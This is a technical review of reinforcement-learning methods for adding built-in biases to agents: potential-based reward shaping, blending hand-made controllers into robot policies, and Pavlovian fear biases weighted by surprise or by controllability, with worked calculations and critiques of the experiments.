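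Ng and colleagues also showed that any other form of bonus can make the best policy worse in some environment. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, cautions that this does not prove every other bonus does harm. In the loop, a plain bonus of 0.1 is harmless, but the designer has to know the discount factor, the layout and the value of the food to tell. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies rewards written by language models, adds that giving a bonus only once prevents the agent from accumulating it but can still change which path the agent prefers.

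### The same thing as a starting value

Wiewiora proved that a potential-based bonus has the same effect as a change in starting values. Take two agents that use Q-learning, a standard method for learning action values Q(s, a). One starts with some table of values and receives the bonus. The other gets no bonus, but its table starts higher by Φ(s) in each situation. Both go through the same experience. The prediction error of the agent with the bonus is

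r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and that of the agent without it is

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, so we can move it outside the maximum, and the two errors are then equal. Each update changes both tables by the same amount, so they always differ by Φ(s). This offset cancels in the softmax rule, so both agents choose with the same probabilities. Their probabilities also match if both agents always take the highest-valued action, or do so except when they occasionally act at random.

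For an agent that keeps its values in a table, Wiewiora therefore recommends adding the potential to the table's initial values instead of adding a bonus to the reward. The bonus may still be useful when situations vary continuously and there is no table.

The equivalence also shows why this bonus cannot make the pigeon agent peck. A situation's potential cancels when the agent compares the actions available there, just as v cancels in the advantages. The pigeon has only one situation, and either action ends the trial, so both actions receive the same bonus, −Φ(s). In a maze, a potential can attract the agent because different moves lead to squares with different potentials.

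To favour a particular action, the potential has to depend on the action too. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the method in this way. Suppose pecking has a potential of 0.5 and holding back has none. Pecking now costs the agent 0.5 each time, so its learned value sinks towards −0.5, which is too low. To correct for this, the agent adds 0.5 back whenever it compares its actions, and Bahrpeyma stresses that advice of this kind has to act on the selection of actions to be sound. At a learning rate of 0.2, the total score of pecking after n pecks is

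0.5 − 0.5(1 − 0.8^n) = 0.5 × 0.8^n

This too is a starting value that fades. When choosing an action, the agent adds a term that favors pecking, as in the 2006 model, but here the reward includes a matching penalty, so learning gradually cancels the term.

### When the potential is itself learned

A Pavlovian controller learns its predictions, so a potential taken from it changes during training. Bahrpeyma describes a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that allows this if the agent uses the potential's value for one situation at the time it leaves and its value for the next at the time it arrives, so that the terms still cancel. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep improving a potential throughout training.

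Bahrpeyma argues more cautiously that if the potential depends on the agent's own value estimates or stored experience, the result holds only for an enlarged problem that includes the state of the learner, so designers should not claim it for the original task. Many agents learn by replaying stored experience, which can cause a second problem. If a program recalculates the potential of the state the agent enters but keeps the old potential of the state it leaves, the terms no longer cancel. Designers could avoid both problems by training the Pavlovian predictions first and freezing them before the agent starts to learn the task.

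### Conduct during learning

The theorem is about the best policy, which an agent does not follow while it is still learning. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount. It can also make learning more dangerous. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross a 9 by 9 grid with a line of lava that had a single gap. Stepping into the lava ended the episode with no reward. The agents saw only a small area in front of them and had no memory.

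Some agents received a potential based on the straight-line distance to the goal, which ignores obstacles, and others received one based on the shortest safe path. Both potentials were −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. The lava also had a potential of 0, because the theorem requires this of every end state. Halfway to the goal, an agent with the straight-line potential therefore earned a bonus of about 0.5 for stepping into the lava and at most about 0.12 for a step towards the goal. The bonuses add up to the same total over an episode whether the agent reaches the goal or dies in the lava, so dying is never the best policy, but an untrained agent has not learned this yet.

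During the first 500,000 training steps, agents with a 7 by 7 view died in 22.5% of episodes without a bonus, 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line potential. The shortest-path potential made learning faster, but the straight-line potential gave no clear benefit.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tested a bonus for getting closer to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. None of the 20 agents that received it learned either of the study's two tasks, and almost all ended up in loops. Yet a designer who compared only early death rates in the lava task would have chosen this bonus, the worst of these designs. Its agents had the lowest rate, 7.7%, presumably because an agent that circles seldom reaches the lava.

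The experiments cover two small grids with ten runs per condition, and the comparison of death rates was exploratory. Making the potentials positive would turn the bonus for entering lava into a penalty, but the researchers tried this only in a task with walls instead of lava, where 2 of 10 agents never learned.

The theorem also does not apply to a bias that acts directly on choice, such as the permanent term in the 2006 model. The theorem compares policies by the reward they earn, and that term is not a reward.

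### Bonuses that shrink or correct themselves

Another option is to gradually reduce the bonus to zero by the end of training. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method by Behboudian and colleagues that does this. They had found that an earlier method for converting any bonus into potential-based form could still change the best policy.

The 2025 paper proposes a correction instead of a schedule. The agent keeps separate estimates of the task reward and the bonus, and the method cuts the bonus where it would make a worse action look as good as the best one and raises it where it would make the best action look worse. According to Bahrpeyma, this helped in the difficult video game Montezuma's Revenge, where earlier corrections did no better than no bonus. The guarantee assumes that training settles on a stable policy, and the correction relies on the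 agent's estimates, which are least accurate early in training.

### Blending in a hand-made controller

Robotics researchers often have a controller that already does a job safely but not very well, which they call a control prior. Unlike a bonus, it directly affects what the robot does during training. Cheng, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning*, mixed its action with that of a learned controller:

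u = [1/(1 + λ)] u(learned) + [λ/(1 + λ)] u(prior)

The fraction λ/(1 + λ) corresponds to ω, so λ = 0.25 gives the prior a 20% share and λ = 4 gives it 80%. However, the formula averages actions, such as steering angles, whereas the 2006 model averages scores. Actions can be averaged only if they are continuous, and even then the average of two good actions can be bad. For example, if one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the average steers into the tree.

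Cheng and colleagues proved that the mixture reduces variance but can add bias. Variance is how much the learned policy differs between training runs by chance. The mixture multiplies it by (1/(1 + λ))², because scaling a random quantity multiplies its variance by the square of the scaling factor. Bias is the distance between the final policy and the best one. After long training, it can be as large as λ/(1 + λ) times the prior's distance from the best policy. At λ = 4, 4% of the variance remains, but the agent may keep up to 80% of the prior's error.

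Cheng and colleagues tested this on balancing a pole on a cart, on controlling one car in a line of five using recorded road data, and on a racing simulator. Intermediate weights worked best, with λ around 4 for the pole and 5 for the car. The priors in these tests were roughly right for their tasks. The pigeon agent misses most of its food with a Pavlovian weight that high, because the urge to peck is exactly wrong under the omission schedule. Cheng and colleagues say they do not know how bad a prior can be before it stops helping.

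They also let λ vary from moment to moment, raising it when the learned controller's last prediction error was large:

λ(s) = λmax (1 − e^(−C|δ|))

Here δ is the prediction error, and the designer chooses λmax and C. This version performed well in all three tasks and best in the racing simulator.

Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Controller Fusion*, considered prediction error too noisy for this purpose. In their method, each controller proposes an action μ with a standard deviation σ that expresses its uncertainty. The mean of the combined action is

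μ = [μ(learned)·σ²(prior) + μ(prior)·σ²(learned)] / [σ²(prior) + σ²(learned)]

If the prior proposes a turn of 0° with a standard deviation of 1° and the learned controller proposes 10° with a standard deviation of 3°, the robot turns 1° on average. Once more training reduces the learned controller's standard deviation to 0.5°, the robot turns 8° on average. The researchers estimated the learned controller's uncertainty by training ten networks and measuring the spread of their proposals.

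In a navigation task, the learned controller performed 116% better than the prior, compared with 42% for the method of Cheng and colleagues. In a robot-arm task, the improvement was 282%, and the older method failed to learn. Rana and colleagues ran these comparisons themselves, using a different learning algorithm from those in the 2019 paper. They scored the learned controller on its own, so the improvement did not depend on keeping the prior after training.

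The weights still depended on a number set by hand. The prior's measured uncertainty was usually tiny, so the researchers gave it a minimum standard deviation, which usually determined the weight. The agent failed to learn if this minimum was too small, because the prior dominated, or if it was above 1, because the prior had too little influence. A prior that drove straight at the goal and ignored obstacles still sped up learning, but it was prone to collisions.

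More recent robotics systems use related blends, though they do not descend directly from these two methods. *Residual MPC* (2025) adds a learned correction to a controller that plans with a physical model, and keeps the correction close to zero at first to avoid destabilizing the robot. *UniBYD* (2025), which trains robot hands, mixes the learned action with one from an expert demonstration and reduces the expert's share linearly to zero. In *BlenDAgger* (2026), a person can correct a robot while it acts, and the person's share rises when the robot is in a situation unlike its training data or when the person and the robot disagree.

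A fixed schedule guarantees that the built-in influence ends, but it may end before the agent has learned to do without it. Weighting the influence by the agent's uncertainty avoids this, but the influence can come back. When Rana and colleagues moved a trained agent to an unfamiliar arena, its uncertainty rose and the prior took over again. This is useful if the prior is a cautious controller, but a Pavlovian urge will bias the agent most in the places it knows least, whether or not the urge is correct there.

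## Letting uncertainty set the strength of a fear bias

Cheng and colleagues used the size of a robot's last prediction error to set how much of its action came from a hand-made controller. In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025) do something similar with fear. Their simulated agent learns how much pain to expect in each place, and that expectation pushes it to withdraw. The push is strong while outcomes still surprise the agent and weakens as they become predictable. They call the model Pavlovian avoidance learning, and Shan and colleagues cite it as earlier work in the introduction to their paper on navigation agents.

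The model addresses a trade-off between safety and efficiency. An agent in an unfamiliar place has to explore to find rewards, and exploring can hurt it. Ordinary reinforcement learning sums rewards and punishments into a single number, so a large enough reward later can make up for any damage now. That makes little sense for an animal or a robot that may not survive the damage. Mahajan and colleagues measure safety by the total pain an agent suffers while it learns, and efficiency by the total number of steps it takes.

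### Two learned values and a changing weight

The instrumental controller uses Q-learning, with feedback R that is positive for reward and negative for pain. Its prediction error is

δ = R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and each update changes Q(s, a) by αδ, where α is the learning rate, written η in the earlier formulas. The Pavlovian controller learns from pain alone. It uses the punishment p = −min(R, 0), which turns an R of −0.1 into 0.1 and any reward into 0, and estimates how much pain lies ahead:

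Vp(s) ← Vp(s) + α(p + γVp(s′) − Vp(s))

No reward can reduce Vp directly. Suppose a path leads to pain of 0.5 and then a reward of 1. Ignoring discounting, its instrumental value is 0.5, so the path is worth taking. If the reward doubles, the instrumental value rises to 1.5, but Vp at the start of the path is still 0.5.

Expected pain raises the score of withdrawal and of nothing else:

score of a withdrawal action = (1 − ω)Q(s, a) + ωVp(s)

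score of any other action = (1 − ω)Q(s, a)

This fear bias works like the pecking bonus in the 2006 model, except that pain replaces food. The right way to withdraw differs from square to square in a maze, so Mahajan and colleagues first trained an agent in the same maze with only punishments, starting it from random squares. They then used the actions it learned as the built-in withdrawal actions.

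The weight ω depends on a running average of recent surprise. Psychologists call this quantity associability, and it comes from the Pearce-Hall model of conditioning:

Ω ← (1 − αΩ·α)Ω + αΩ·α·|δ|

ω = min(κΩ, 1)

The vertical bars remove the sign of the error, so good and bad surprises count equally. κ converts the average into a weight, and the minimum keeps that weight from exceeding 1. In the main simulation, α is 0.1 and αΩ is 0.6, so each new error enters the average with a weight of 0.06. κ is 6.5 and Ω starts at 0.

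The table shows the first three updates for two agents, calculated from these equations. All values start at 0, and each agent repeats one action and gets the same result each time. One lands on a painful square (R = −0.1) and the other reaches the goal (R = 1).

| Update | Pain: error δ | Pain: Ω | Pain: ω | Goal: error δ | Goal: Ω | Goal: ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.100 | 0.006 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.060 | 0.39 |
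| 2 | −0.090 | 0.011 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.110 | 0.72 |
| 3 | −0.081 | 0.015 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.152 | 0.99 |

Finding the goal raises the fear weight ten times as much as finding pain, because the goal is worth ten times as much and the rule ignores the sign. The second agent has nothing to fear, so Vp is 0 and it has no bias toward withdrawing. But its learned values have a weight of only 0.01, so for a while it chooses almost at random in the place where it just found the reward. The fear weight falls again only as later updates produce smaller errors.

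The rule also gives no protection at the start. Both Ω and Vp begin at 0, so the agent has to experience pain before the fear bias can affect its actions. That is acceptable for mild pain, but not for a hazard that destroys the agent on first contact.

### Less pain for a modest number of extra steps

The main test was a maze with the start in the top right corner, a goal worth 1 in the bottom left, and painful squares worth −0.1 in between. Agents moved as intended 90% of the time and slipped to each side 5% of the time. Mahajan and colleagues compared an unbiased Q-learner with agents that had ω fixed at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and with an agent that used the flexible rule. They ran each agent for 1,000 episodes and averaged the results over 10 runs.

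A fixed bias reduced pain. Raising its weight ω, up to 0.5, reduced pain further but increased the number of steps. At ω = 0.9, the agent did badly on both measures. The flexible agent suffered almost as little pain as the agent with ω = 0.5, the safest of the three fixed settings, and took far fewer steps. Its bias weight rose early in training and then declined. The paper plots these comparisons as curves, so the number of steps saved is hard to state exactly.

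More fear can mean more pain because an episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal, so an agent that keeps backing away stays among the hazards. A simplified calculation, which is not in the paper, gives the strength of the effect. The discount factor γ is 0.99, so ten steps from the goal, a step towards it is worth 0.914 and a step away 0.895, a difference of about 0.018. If the built-in withdrawal leads away from the goal, the agent prefers to withdraw once ωVp exceeds (1 − ω) × 0.018. With ω = 0.1, that takes an expected pain Vp of about 0.16, which is more than a painful square inflicts. With ω = 0.5, it takes 0.018. With ω = 0.9, it takes only 0.002, and touching a painful square once is enough because that sets Vp to 0.01. The agent then wanders, and every move alongside a painful square carries a 5% chance of slipping onto it.

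The training schedule probably makes this worse. Choice sharpness β rises from 1 to 26 over the first 1,000 episodes. As in the omission schedule, sharper choice helps an agent only if the right action has the higher score.

### A constant bias can hide the better goal

A constant bias affects what an agent learns as well as how it acts at each step, because the agent updates only the values of actions it tries. Mahajan and colleagues showed this in a T-shaped maze with a reward of 0.1 on the left and 1 on the right. Reaching the right-hand goal meant crossing a painful patch with a penalty of at least 0.5. After discounting, the right was slightly better, and the unbiased agent went to each goal about equally often. As the fixed ω increased, agents crossed the patch less often, so they had less chance to learn that the reward outweighed the pain, and the high value of the right-hand goal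 no longer spread back along the path to it.

Mahajan and colleagues present this as both a strength and a drawback. They argue that a separate memory of punishment, which later rewards cannot erase, softly limits the agent's losses. But they ran the T-maze only with fixed weights. Under the flexible rule, the memory would remain but its influence would shrink with ω, so in a predictable maze the agent would eventually go back to choosing by total value, which would weaken the lasting limit on losses.

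A third maze offered three routes with different amounts of pain. A fixed bias made the agent safer up to ω = 0.7, but above that, pain and the number of steps both increased. At 0.9, the agent spent much of its time on the longest route, which had no painful squares, but it learned the value of the goal poorly and still occasionally entered painful squares while it searched.

The best fixed weight therefore depends on the maze. In an appendix, Mahajan and colleagues add a world with a moving predator, where contact brings a penalty of 1 and ends the episode, and a maze with painful walls, taken from earlier work on MaxPain, another agent with a separate pain module. Each also had its own best fixed ω. In another run, they moved the goal to a different corner after 500 episodes. The flexible agent found the new goal efficiently, while an agent with ω fixed at 0.5 behaved more rigidly and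 spread less of the new goal's value through the maze.

Mahajan and colleagues also built a small world to represent chronic pain, in which the agent has to move to escape. An agent with a constant fear bias often remained stuck in pain, in the same spiral of freezing and punishment calculated earlier for active avoidance. The flexible agent escaped, probably because, under the equations, pain that comes every time soon stops being surprising, so ω falls even while the pain continues. They compare the stuck agent to the 25% of rats in a 2020 experiment that failed to learn an avoidance task because they froze. They suggest that patients with anxiety or chronic pain may be unable to turn fear down when a situation becomes predictable, which would be a different fault from having too much fear throughout.

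### Is the gain due to flexibility?

The flexible rule had an advantage in these comparisons. Mahajan and colleagues searched over αΩ and κ separately for each maze and kept values that did well on a combined score,

1 / (P² + S²)

where P is the total pain and S the total number of steps, each divided by the worst total in that run. The fixed agents in the main maze had only three settings, with nothing between 0.1 and 0.5. The flexible agent's weight ended at 0.42, so an obvious comparison is an agent with ω fixed at 0.42 from the start, and the paper does not report one for this maze. Some of the improvement over 0.5 could come from a better average weight, without any need for it to change over time.

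Mahajan and colleagues claim only that some setting of the two numbers they tuned eases the trade-off in each maze, and they show that nearby settings work too. They also advise readers to look at pain and steps separately, since the combined score can weight one more heavily than the other.

*eLife* published the reviewers' reports with the replies. Its editors called the work important and its evidence convincing, but one reviewer thought the simulations did not show that a separate fear system has any advantage. The reviewer suggested that a plain Q-learner might behave the same way if punishments were larger. This looks right in the T-maze, where doubling every punishment raises the penalty for the painful patch to at least 1, which cancels the right-hand reward and leaves the left-hand goal as the better choice. In their reply, Mahajan and colleagues accept that an instrumental system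 more sensitive to punishment might produce similar behaviour, and say they do not argue that the Pavlovian system is necessary. They defend it as a plausible account of how brains implement such sensitivity, because researchers know much more about the brain circuits for fear than about any that scale punishment.

Brain circuits matter less to someone building an agent. The remaining difference is that enlarged punishments permanently change what the agent is trying to achieve, while an agent with the flexible bias still learns its values from the original rewards, and the bias would stop affecting its choices if ω reached 0. A designer could also enlarge punishments at first and shrink them later, but the study did not include that comparison either.

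The same reviewer objected that the agent is not strictly safe, because a large enough reward will still draw it into a fatal action. The blend cannot prevent this at any fixed ω below 1, because fear adds ωVp to one action's score and a large enough Q on another action outweighs it. The reviewer concluded that the model helps against too much accumulated pain but not against instant destruction, and suggested a fixed threshold beyond which the agent stops considering a course of action.

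Another reviewer asked about conditional value at risk, which judges an action by the average of its worst outcomes, say the worst 5%. Mahajan and colleagues agree that it can produce similarly cautious choices. They call it the right solution to the wrong problem, because the agent then tries to improve only its worst outcomes, and they call the Pavlovian bias the wrong solution to the right problem. The reviewer also pointed out that pre-training the withdrawal actions would expose a real agent to a lot of danger. Mahajan and colleagues reply that evolution did this training for animals. A robot has no such history, so its designer must program the withdrawal actions by hand or train them where damage matters little.

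### Shocks from virtual jellyfish

Mahajan and colleagues tested whether people adjust fear in this way, recruiting 30 adults and analysing data from 28. Each participant wore a virtual-reality headset and saw a jellyfish turn one of four colours, then had to touch it or pull their hand back. Either action could lead to an electric shock, set at 80% of the strongest level the participant was willing to tolerate throughout the experiment.

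There were 240 trials, 60 for each colour. Touching was correct for the first colour and withdrawing was correct for the second. The correct action avoided the shock 80% of the time and the wrong one 20% of the time. For the first 120 trials, the other two colours carried a 50% chance of a shock whatever the participant did. After that, one followed the first colour's rule and the other followed the second's. If people relax their fear as outcomes become more certain, they should make fewer needless withdrawals in the second half.

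Participants received 89 shocks on average, compared with 120 expected from guessing and about 66 from perfect play, so they clearly learned. However, the direct measures of fear showed no significant effect. The bias towards withdrawal in the first half came close to significance (p = 0.0504 for choices and 0.088 for reaction times), but there was little sign that it declined later (p = 0.76 and 0.15). Mahajan and colleagues explain that these measures are noisy because they do not separate fearful withdrawals from random ones or account for participants' general preference for touching the jellyfish.

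The evidence for flexible fear therefore comes from fitting models. Mahajan and colleagues compared four, each extending the one before, first on choices alone and then on choices with reaction times. For the reaction times they used a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up towards one of two responses, and does so faster when the responses' scores differ more. The numbers below, from their appendix, are estimates of how badly each model predicts data left out of the fit, so lower is better.

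| Model | Choices | Choices and reaction times |
|---|---|---|
| Learning only | 8201.5 | 12539.1 |
| + general preference for touching or withdrawing | 7960.0 | 12303.0 |
| + fixed fear bias | 7947.8 | 12296.4 |
| + flexible fear bias | 7863.8 | 12205.5 |

Adding the general preference improved the fit most. Adding a fixed fear bias improved it by only 12 points for choices and 7 with reaction times included. Letting ω vary improved it by a further 84 and 91 points, respectively. In the fitted model, ω declined over the trials, much as it did in the maze.

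But the flexible model changes more than fear. For any cue, the lead of touching over withdrawing is

(1 − ω)(Q(touch) − Q(withdraw)) + b − ωVp

where b is the general preference. When ω falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the fear term shrinks to a third, and the weight on what the participant has learned doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. Someone who simply chose more consistently with practice, with no change in fear, would show that second effect. None of the four models lets choice sharpness rise over time, so the comparison cannot rule this out. The weak showing of the fixed fear bias, together with the lack of any clear decline in the direct measures, makes this explanation worth testing.

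The order of the halves leaves a similar doubt, because outcomes became more certain for everyone in the second half, when they were also more practised and more used to shocks. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter test would include cues that become less certain. They also recorded brain activity, muscle activity and skin conductance, which might have shown fear more directly, but movement spoiled the recordings.

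One reviewer also doubted that the task has much to do with real fear, asking who would touch a stinging jellyfish so many times and where in nature pulling away from one leads to a sting. The first complaint is a little unfair, since many of the shocks followed withdrawals. The second is harder to answer, because any test of the bias needs cases where withdrawal is wrong. In reply, the authors claim only that the experiment shows a flexible bias can describe behaviour in one task, and they leave more natural behaviour, such as escape, to later work.

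### Surprise that never goes away

The flexible agent's weight settled at 0.42 rather than 0 because one move in ten slipped. An agent can learn how often it slips but cannot predict when, so it keeps making prediction errors. At κ = 6.5, a weight of 0.42 corresponds to an average absolute error of about 0.065, which another thousand episodes would not remove.

In a simpler case, suppose a shock worth −1 comes with probability q whatever the agent does. The learned value settles at −q. The prediction is then off by 1 − q when the shock comes and by q when it does not, so the average absolute error is 2q(1 − q). That is 0.5 for a shock on half the trials and 0.32 for one on a fifth of them. More experience does not reduce this error, even though the learned value is correct.

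Some extra caution is reasonable on a slippery floor, but the agent learned its instrumental values there, so they already include the average harm from slipping. Adding the permanent bias counts that danger twice. The bias would be strongest where outcomes are most random, whether or not avoidance helps. Unpredictable rewards have the same effect on ω as unpredictable pain.

An estimate of the agent's own ignorance would behave differently. *Human Pavlovian fear conditioning conforms to probabilistic learning* (Tzovara, Korn and Bach, 2018) compared such an estimate with associability in three experiments where one cue came with a shock half the time and another never did. Mahajan and colleagues had justified associability partly by its match with skin conductance, a measure of sweating that rises with fear. Associability did match skin conductance best among the simpler models, but a model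 that keeps a probability distribution over the possible shock rates explained it better in all three experiments, once the comparison allowed for the number of parameters. The two were close in raw fit, and associability was ahead in one experiment.

The distinction matters for ω because the distribution over possible shock rates narrows with experience even if the shocks stay random. If an agent starts with every shock rate equally likely, the variance of its estimate is 0.083. After 10 trials with 5 shocks it is 0.019, and after 40 trials with 20 shocks it is 0.006. The average absolute prediction error stays at 0.5. A fear weight based on the variance would therefore fade, but one based on associability would not. Mahajan and colleagues mention a formal account of uncertainty as future work.

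Change is another source of surprise. In *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, Piray and Daw (2021) separate random noise in outcomes, which they call stochasticity, from the speed at which the true value changes, which they call volatility. Both make outcomes harder to predict, but they call for opposite responses. In the standard statistical solution the best learning rate is

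(w + v) / (w + v + s)

where w is the learner's current uncertainty, v the volatility and s the stochasticity. With w = 1, v = 1 and s = 2, the rate is 0.5. If v rises to 5 the learner should correct 75% of each error, because old experience is out of date. If s rises to 10 instead, it should correct only 17%, because each outcome carries little information. The two leave different traces over time: when the true value drifts, successive outcomes resemble each other, whereas noise weakens the resemblance. An average of absolute errors discards that information.

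An agent that uses associability therefore gives fear the same weight in a place it has just entered, a place that has recently changed and a place that is merely noisy. More caution seems sensible in the first two while the agent learns, but in the third it has nothing left to learn. Piray and Daw suggest that anxious people may make a related mistake, treating noise as a sign that the world has changed.

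A designer also has to match κ to the size of the rewards. If every reward and punishment in the maze were ten times as large, the errors would be too, and κΩ would settle at 4.2 instead of 0.42. The rule would cap that at 1, so the agent would act on fear alone and ignore what it had learned about the goal, even though only the units of the task had changed. A rule tuned in a simulator with small punishments could fail in a setting with large ones. Dividing the error by the typical size of the rewards would remove the dependence on units, but the agent would first need to experience those rewards.

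Finally, surprise is a poor guide to how much control an agent has. Mahajan and colleagues say that outcome uncertainty effectively measures uncontrollability, and the two went together in the jellyfish task, but they don't always. If a shock always follows a cue, whatever the agent does, the agent has no control, yet once it has learned this, its prediction errors vanish and ω falls to 0. An agent that can prevent a shock on 80% of trials by choosing the right action has a good deal of control, but its errors continue and so does the bias. To tell these cases apart, an agent has to compare how well it can predict outcomes with and without taking its own actions into account.

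## Letting controllability set the strength of the bias

A weight driven by surprise, such as associability, does not measure how much control an agent has. Dorfman and Gershman (2019), in *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, propose a rule that estimates control directly. Their learner predicts each outcome twice, once from the cue alone and once from the cue and the action together. If knowing the action improves the predictions, the learner treats outcomes as controllable and lowers the Pavlovian weight ω; otherwise it raises ω. This would suit a designer, because the bias is strongest where the choice of action doesn't affect the outcome, so the bias can do little harm there.

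### Two predictors and a running score

The Pavlovian predictor estimates the chance of a reward after each cue, θ(s), and the instrumental predictor estimates it for each pair of cue and action, θ(s,a). Both learn from prediction errors, with a learning rate that shrinks as observations accumulate. The instrumental predictor can represent anything the Pavlovian one can, plus the effects of actions, but it has to divide the same observations between two actions, so each estimate is based on fewer of them.

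To combine the two, Dorfman and Gershman use Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by its probability given the data so far. The Pavlovian weight ω is then the probability that outcomes are uncontrollable. The agent tracks it through its log odds, L = ln(ω/(1 − ω)), and updates L after every outcome:

ΔL = ln[θ(s)/θ(s,a)] if a reward came

ΔL = ln[(1 − θ(s))/(1 − θ(s,a))] if none came

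L is measured in nats, the unit of evidence used with natural logarithms. It rises when the Pavlovian predictor gave the actual outcome the higher probability, and falls when the instrumental predictor did. Dorfman and Gershman start L at 0.5, so ω starts at 0.62.

To choose between acting and holding still, the model weights the instrumental values by 1 − ω and adds ωθ(s) only to the score of acting. This is the 2006 choice rule of Dayan and colleagues in different notation, except that ω varies.

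Suppose that acting is rewarded on 75% of trials and holding still on 25%, that the agent tries both equally often, and that it has already learned these rates. The cue alone then predicts a reward half the time. If the agent acts and is rewarded, L changes by ln(0.5/0.75), or −0.41. If it acts and gets nothing, L changes by ln(0.5/0.25), or +0.69. The average change per trial is −0.131 when the agent acts and, by symmetry, the same when it holds still. Over ten trials, this average change takes L from 0.5 to about −0.81, which lowers ω from 0.62 to about 0.31. If the agent has to learn the rates from scratch, ω falls a little more slowly. If each of its estimates starts at 0.5, with as much confidence as one reward and one failure would give, its average L after ten trials corresponds to an ω of about 0.37.

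### Why the simpler predictor wins when actions do not matter

When actions have no effect, both predictors end up with the same estimates, but the Pavlovian predictor still gains because it reaches them sooner. Suppose an agent with those same starting estimates gets food on every trial, whatever it does. On the first trial it pecks. Both predictors had given food a probability of 0.5, so L doesn't change. The Pavlovian estimate then rises to 2/3, as does the instrumental estimate for pecking, but the instrumental estimate for holding back is still 0.5. On the second trial the agent holds back and gets food again. The Pavlovian predictor had given this a probability of 2/3 and the instrumental predictor only 1/2, so L rises by 0.29 and ω goes from 0.62 to 0.69. After ten trials, five with each action, ω is 0.84.

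Statisticians call this effect Bayesian Occam's razor. A flexible model spreads its probability over many possible data sets, including those in which pecking works and holding back does not, so it assigns less probability to the data that actually occur. Dorfman and Gershman also describe the effect as protection against overfitting. After a few trials, one action will look better than the other by chance, and the instrumental predictor will fit that difference as if it were real.

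Evidence for control builds up much faster than evidence against it. In the 75/25 example, evidence for control grows by 0.131 nats on every trial. When rewards arrive at random half the time, the evidence against control grows only with the logarithm of the number of trials, so it takes ten times as many trials to add another 1.15 nats, while nine controllable trials provide as much. Dorfman and Gershman write that the instrumental predictor will always win once there are enough data. Under their update rule, that is true if actions make some difference, however small, but if they make none, ω climbs slowly towards 1.

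The Bayesian argument justifies the size of the weight but not the direction of the bias. In an uncontrollable world every action has the same expected reward, θ(s), so a strict average would add ωθ(s) to the scores of both acting and holding still. These additions would cancel. The agent would choose more randomly while it was unsure of its control, but it would have no bias towards acting. The model's bias comes from a further assumption, that a promising cue prompts action, which Dorfman and Gershman take from earlier work on Pavlovian responses. A designer who adopts the arbitration still has to decide which reflex goes with which prediction, and can't use the inference to check that decision.

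### A captured agent produces no evidence

The rate of 0.131 nats depends on the agent trying both actions equally often. If the agent mostly takes one action, the prediction from the cue alone moves towards the prediction for that action, and the difference between the predictors shrinks. The next table gives the average evidence for control with the same payoffs. The result is the same whether the agent favours the better or the worse action.

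| Share of trials with the built-in response | Evidence for control per trial (nats) | Trials needed to bring ω from 0.62 to 0.31 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.131 | 10 |
| 90% | 0.049 | 27 |
| 99% | 0.005 | about 240 |
| 100% | 0 | never |

At 100%, θ(s) and θ(s,a) are estimated from exactly the same trials, so if they start equal they stay equal and L never changes. Dorfman and Gershman do not say so, but their rule implies that the arbiter cannot learn from an agent that always follows its bias. The weight is then highest, and slowest to change, in the agent whose bias most needs reducing.

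How likely this is depends on whether the cue promises reward or threatens harm. As in the earlier calculations for the omission schedule and active avoidance, the capture is self-limiting with rewards and self-reinforcing with threats. Suppose that holding still leads to a loss on 75% of trials and acting leads to one on 25%, that fear follows the same formula with the sign reversed, and that choice sharpness β is 20. At ω = 0.62, an agent whose values have settled acts on about 0.4% of trials. It gains roughly 0.002 nats per trial, so the weight takes hundreds of trials to change much.

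An agent that starts without fear is in less danger, because it tries both actions before its fear builds up and may gather enough evidence in that time. The risk is greater for an agent that starts with fear it learned elsewhere or that its designer installed. Forcing this agent to take the other action on one trial in ten would restore the rate to about 0.049 nats, but would deliberately expose it at times to whatever it fears.

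### Two experiments with a decoy

Dorfman and Gershman tested the theory on people with a go/no-go task that had rewards but no losses. Participants saw coloured squares and could press the space bar or leave it. For one square, pressing led to a reward on 75% of trials, and for another, not pressing did. These two squares were the same for everyone. A third square, the decoy, set the level of control. In the low-control condition it gave a reward half the time, and in the high-control condition pressing for it led to a reward 80% of the time. Each square appeared 40 times per condition. In the first experiment each participant saw one kind of decoy, and in the second each saw both, in separate blocks.

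The decoy can affect behaviour towards the other two squares because the model keeps a single L for the whole environment. After ten showings of each square, ω would be about 0.11 with the low-control decoy and 0.02 with the high-control one. These figures assume that holding still on the high-control decoy was rewarded 20% of the time, and that participants tried both actions equally and knew the reward probabilities. The theory therefore predicts an early difference that then disappears. Using a single L also means that one noisy part of a task raises the bias everywhere else, which a designer may not want. Keeping a separate L for each cue or place would prevent this, but the agent would then have to learn from scratch how much control it has in each case.

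The researchers recruited 271 and 183 people online and analysed data from 185 and 129 of them, respectively. They excluded anyone who chose wrongly on at least half of all trials or scored below 30% in any one condition. The second criterion removes people who pressed almost every time, some of whom may have had the strongest bias.

The bias was larger under low control in both experiments. The effects were small (Cohen's d was 0.31 between groups in the first experiment and 0.18 within participants in the second) and only just significant (p about 0.04 in both). The bias also shrank over trials in both experiments. The version of the model that updated ω on every trial described more people better than the version that kept ω fixed for each person. The probability that the updating version was the more common in the population, after allowing for chance, was above 0.99 in each experiment.

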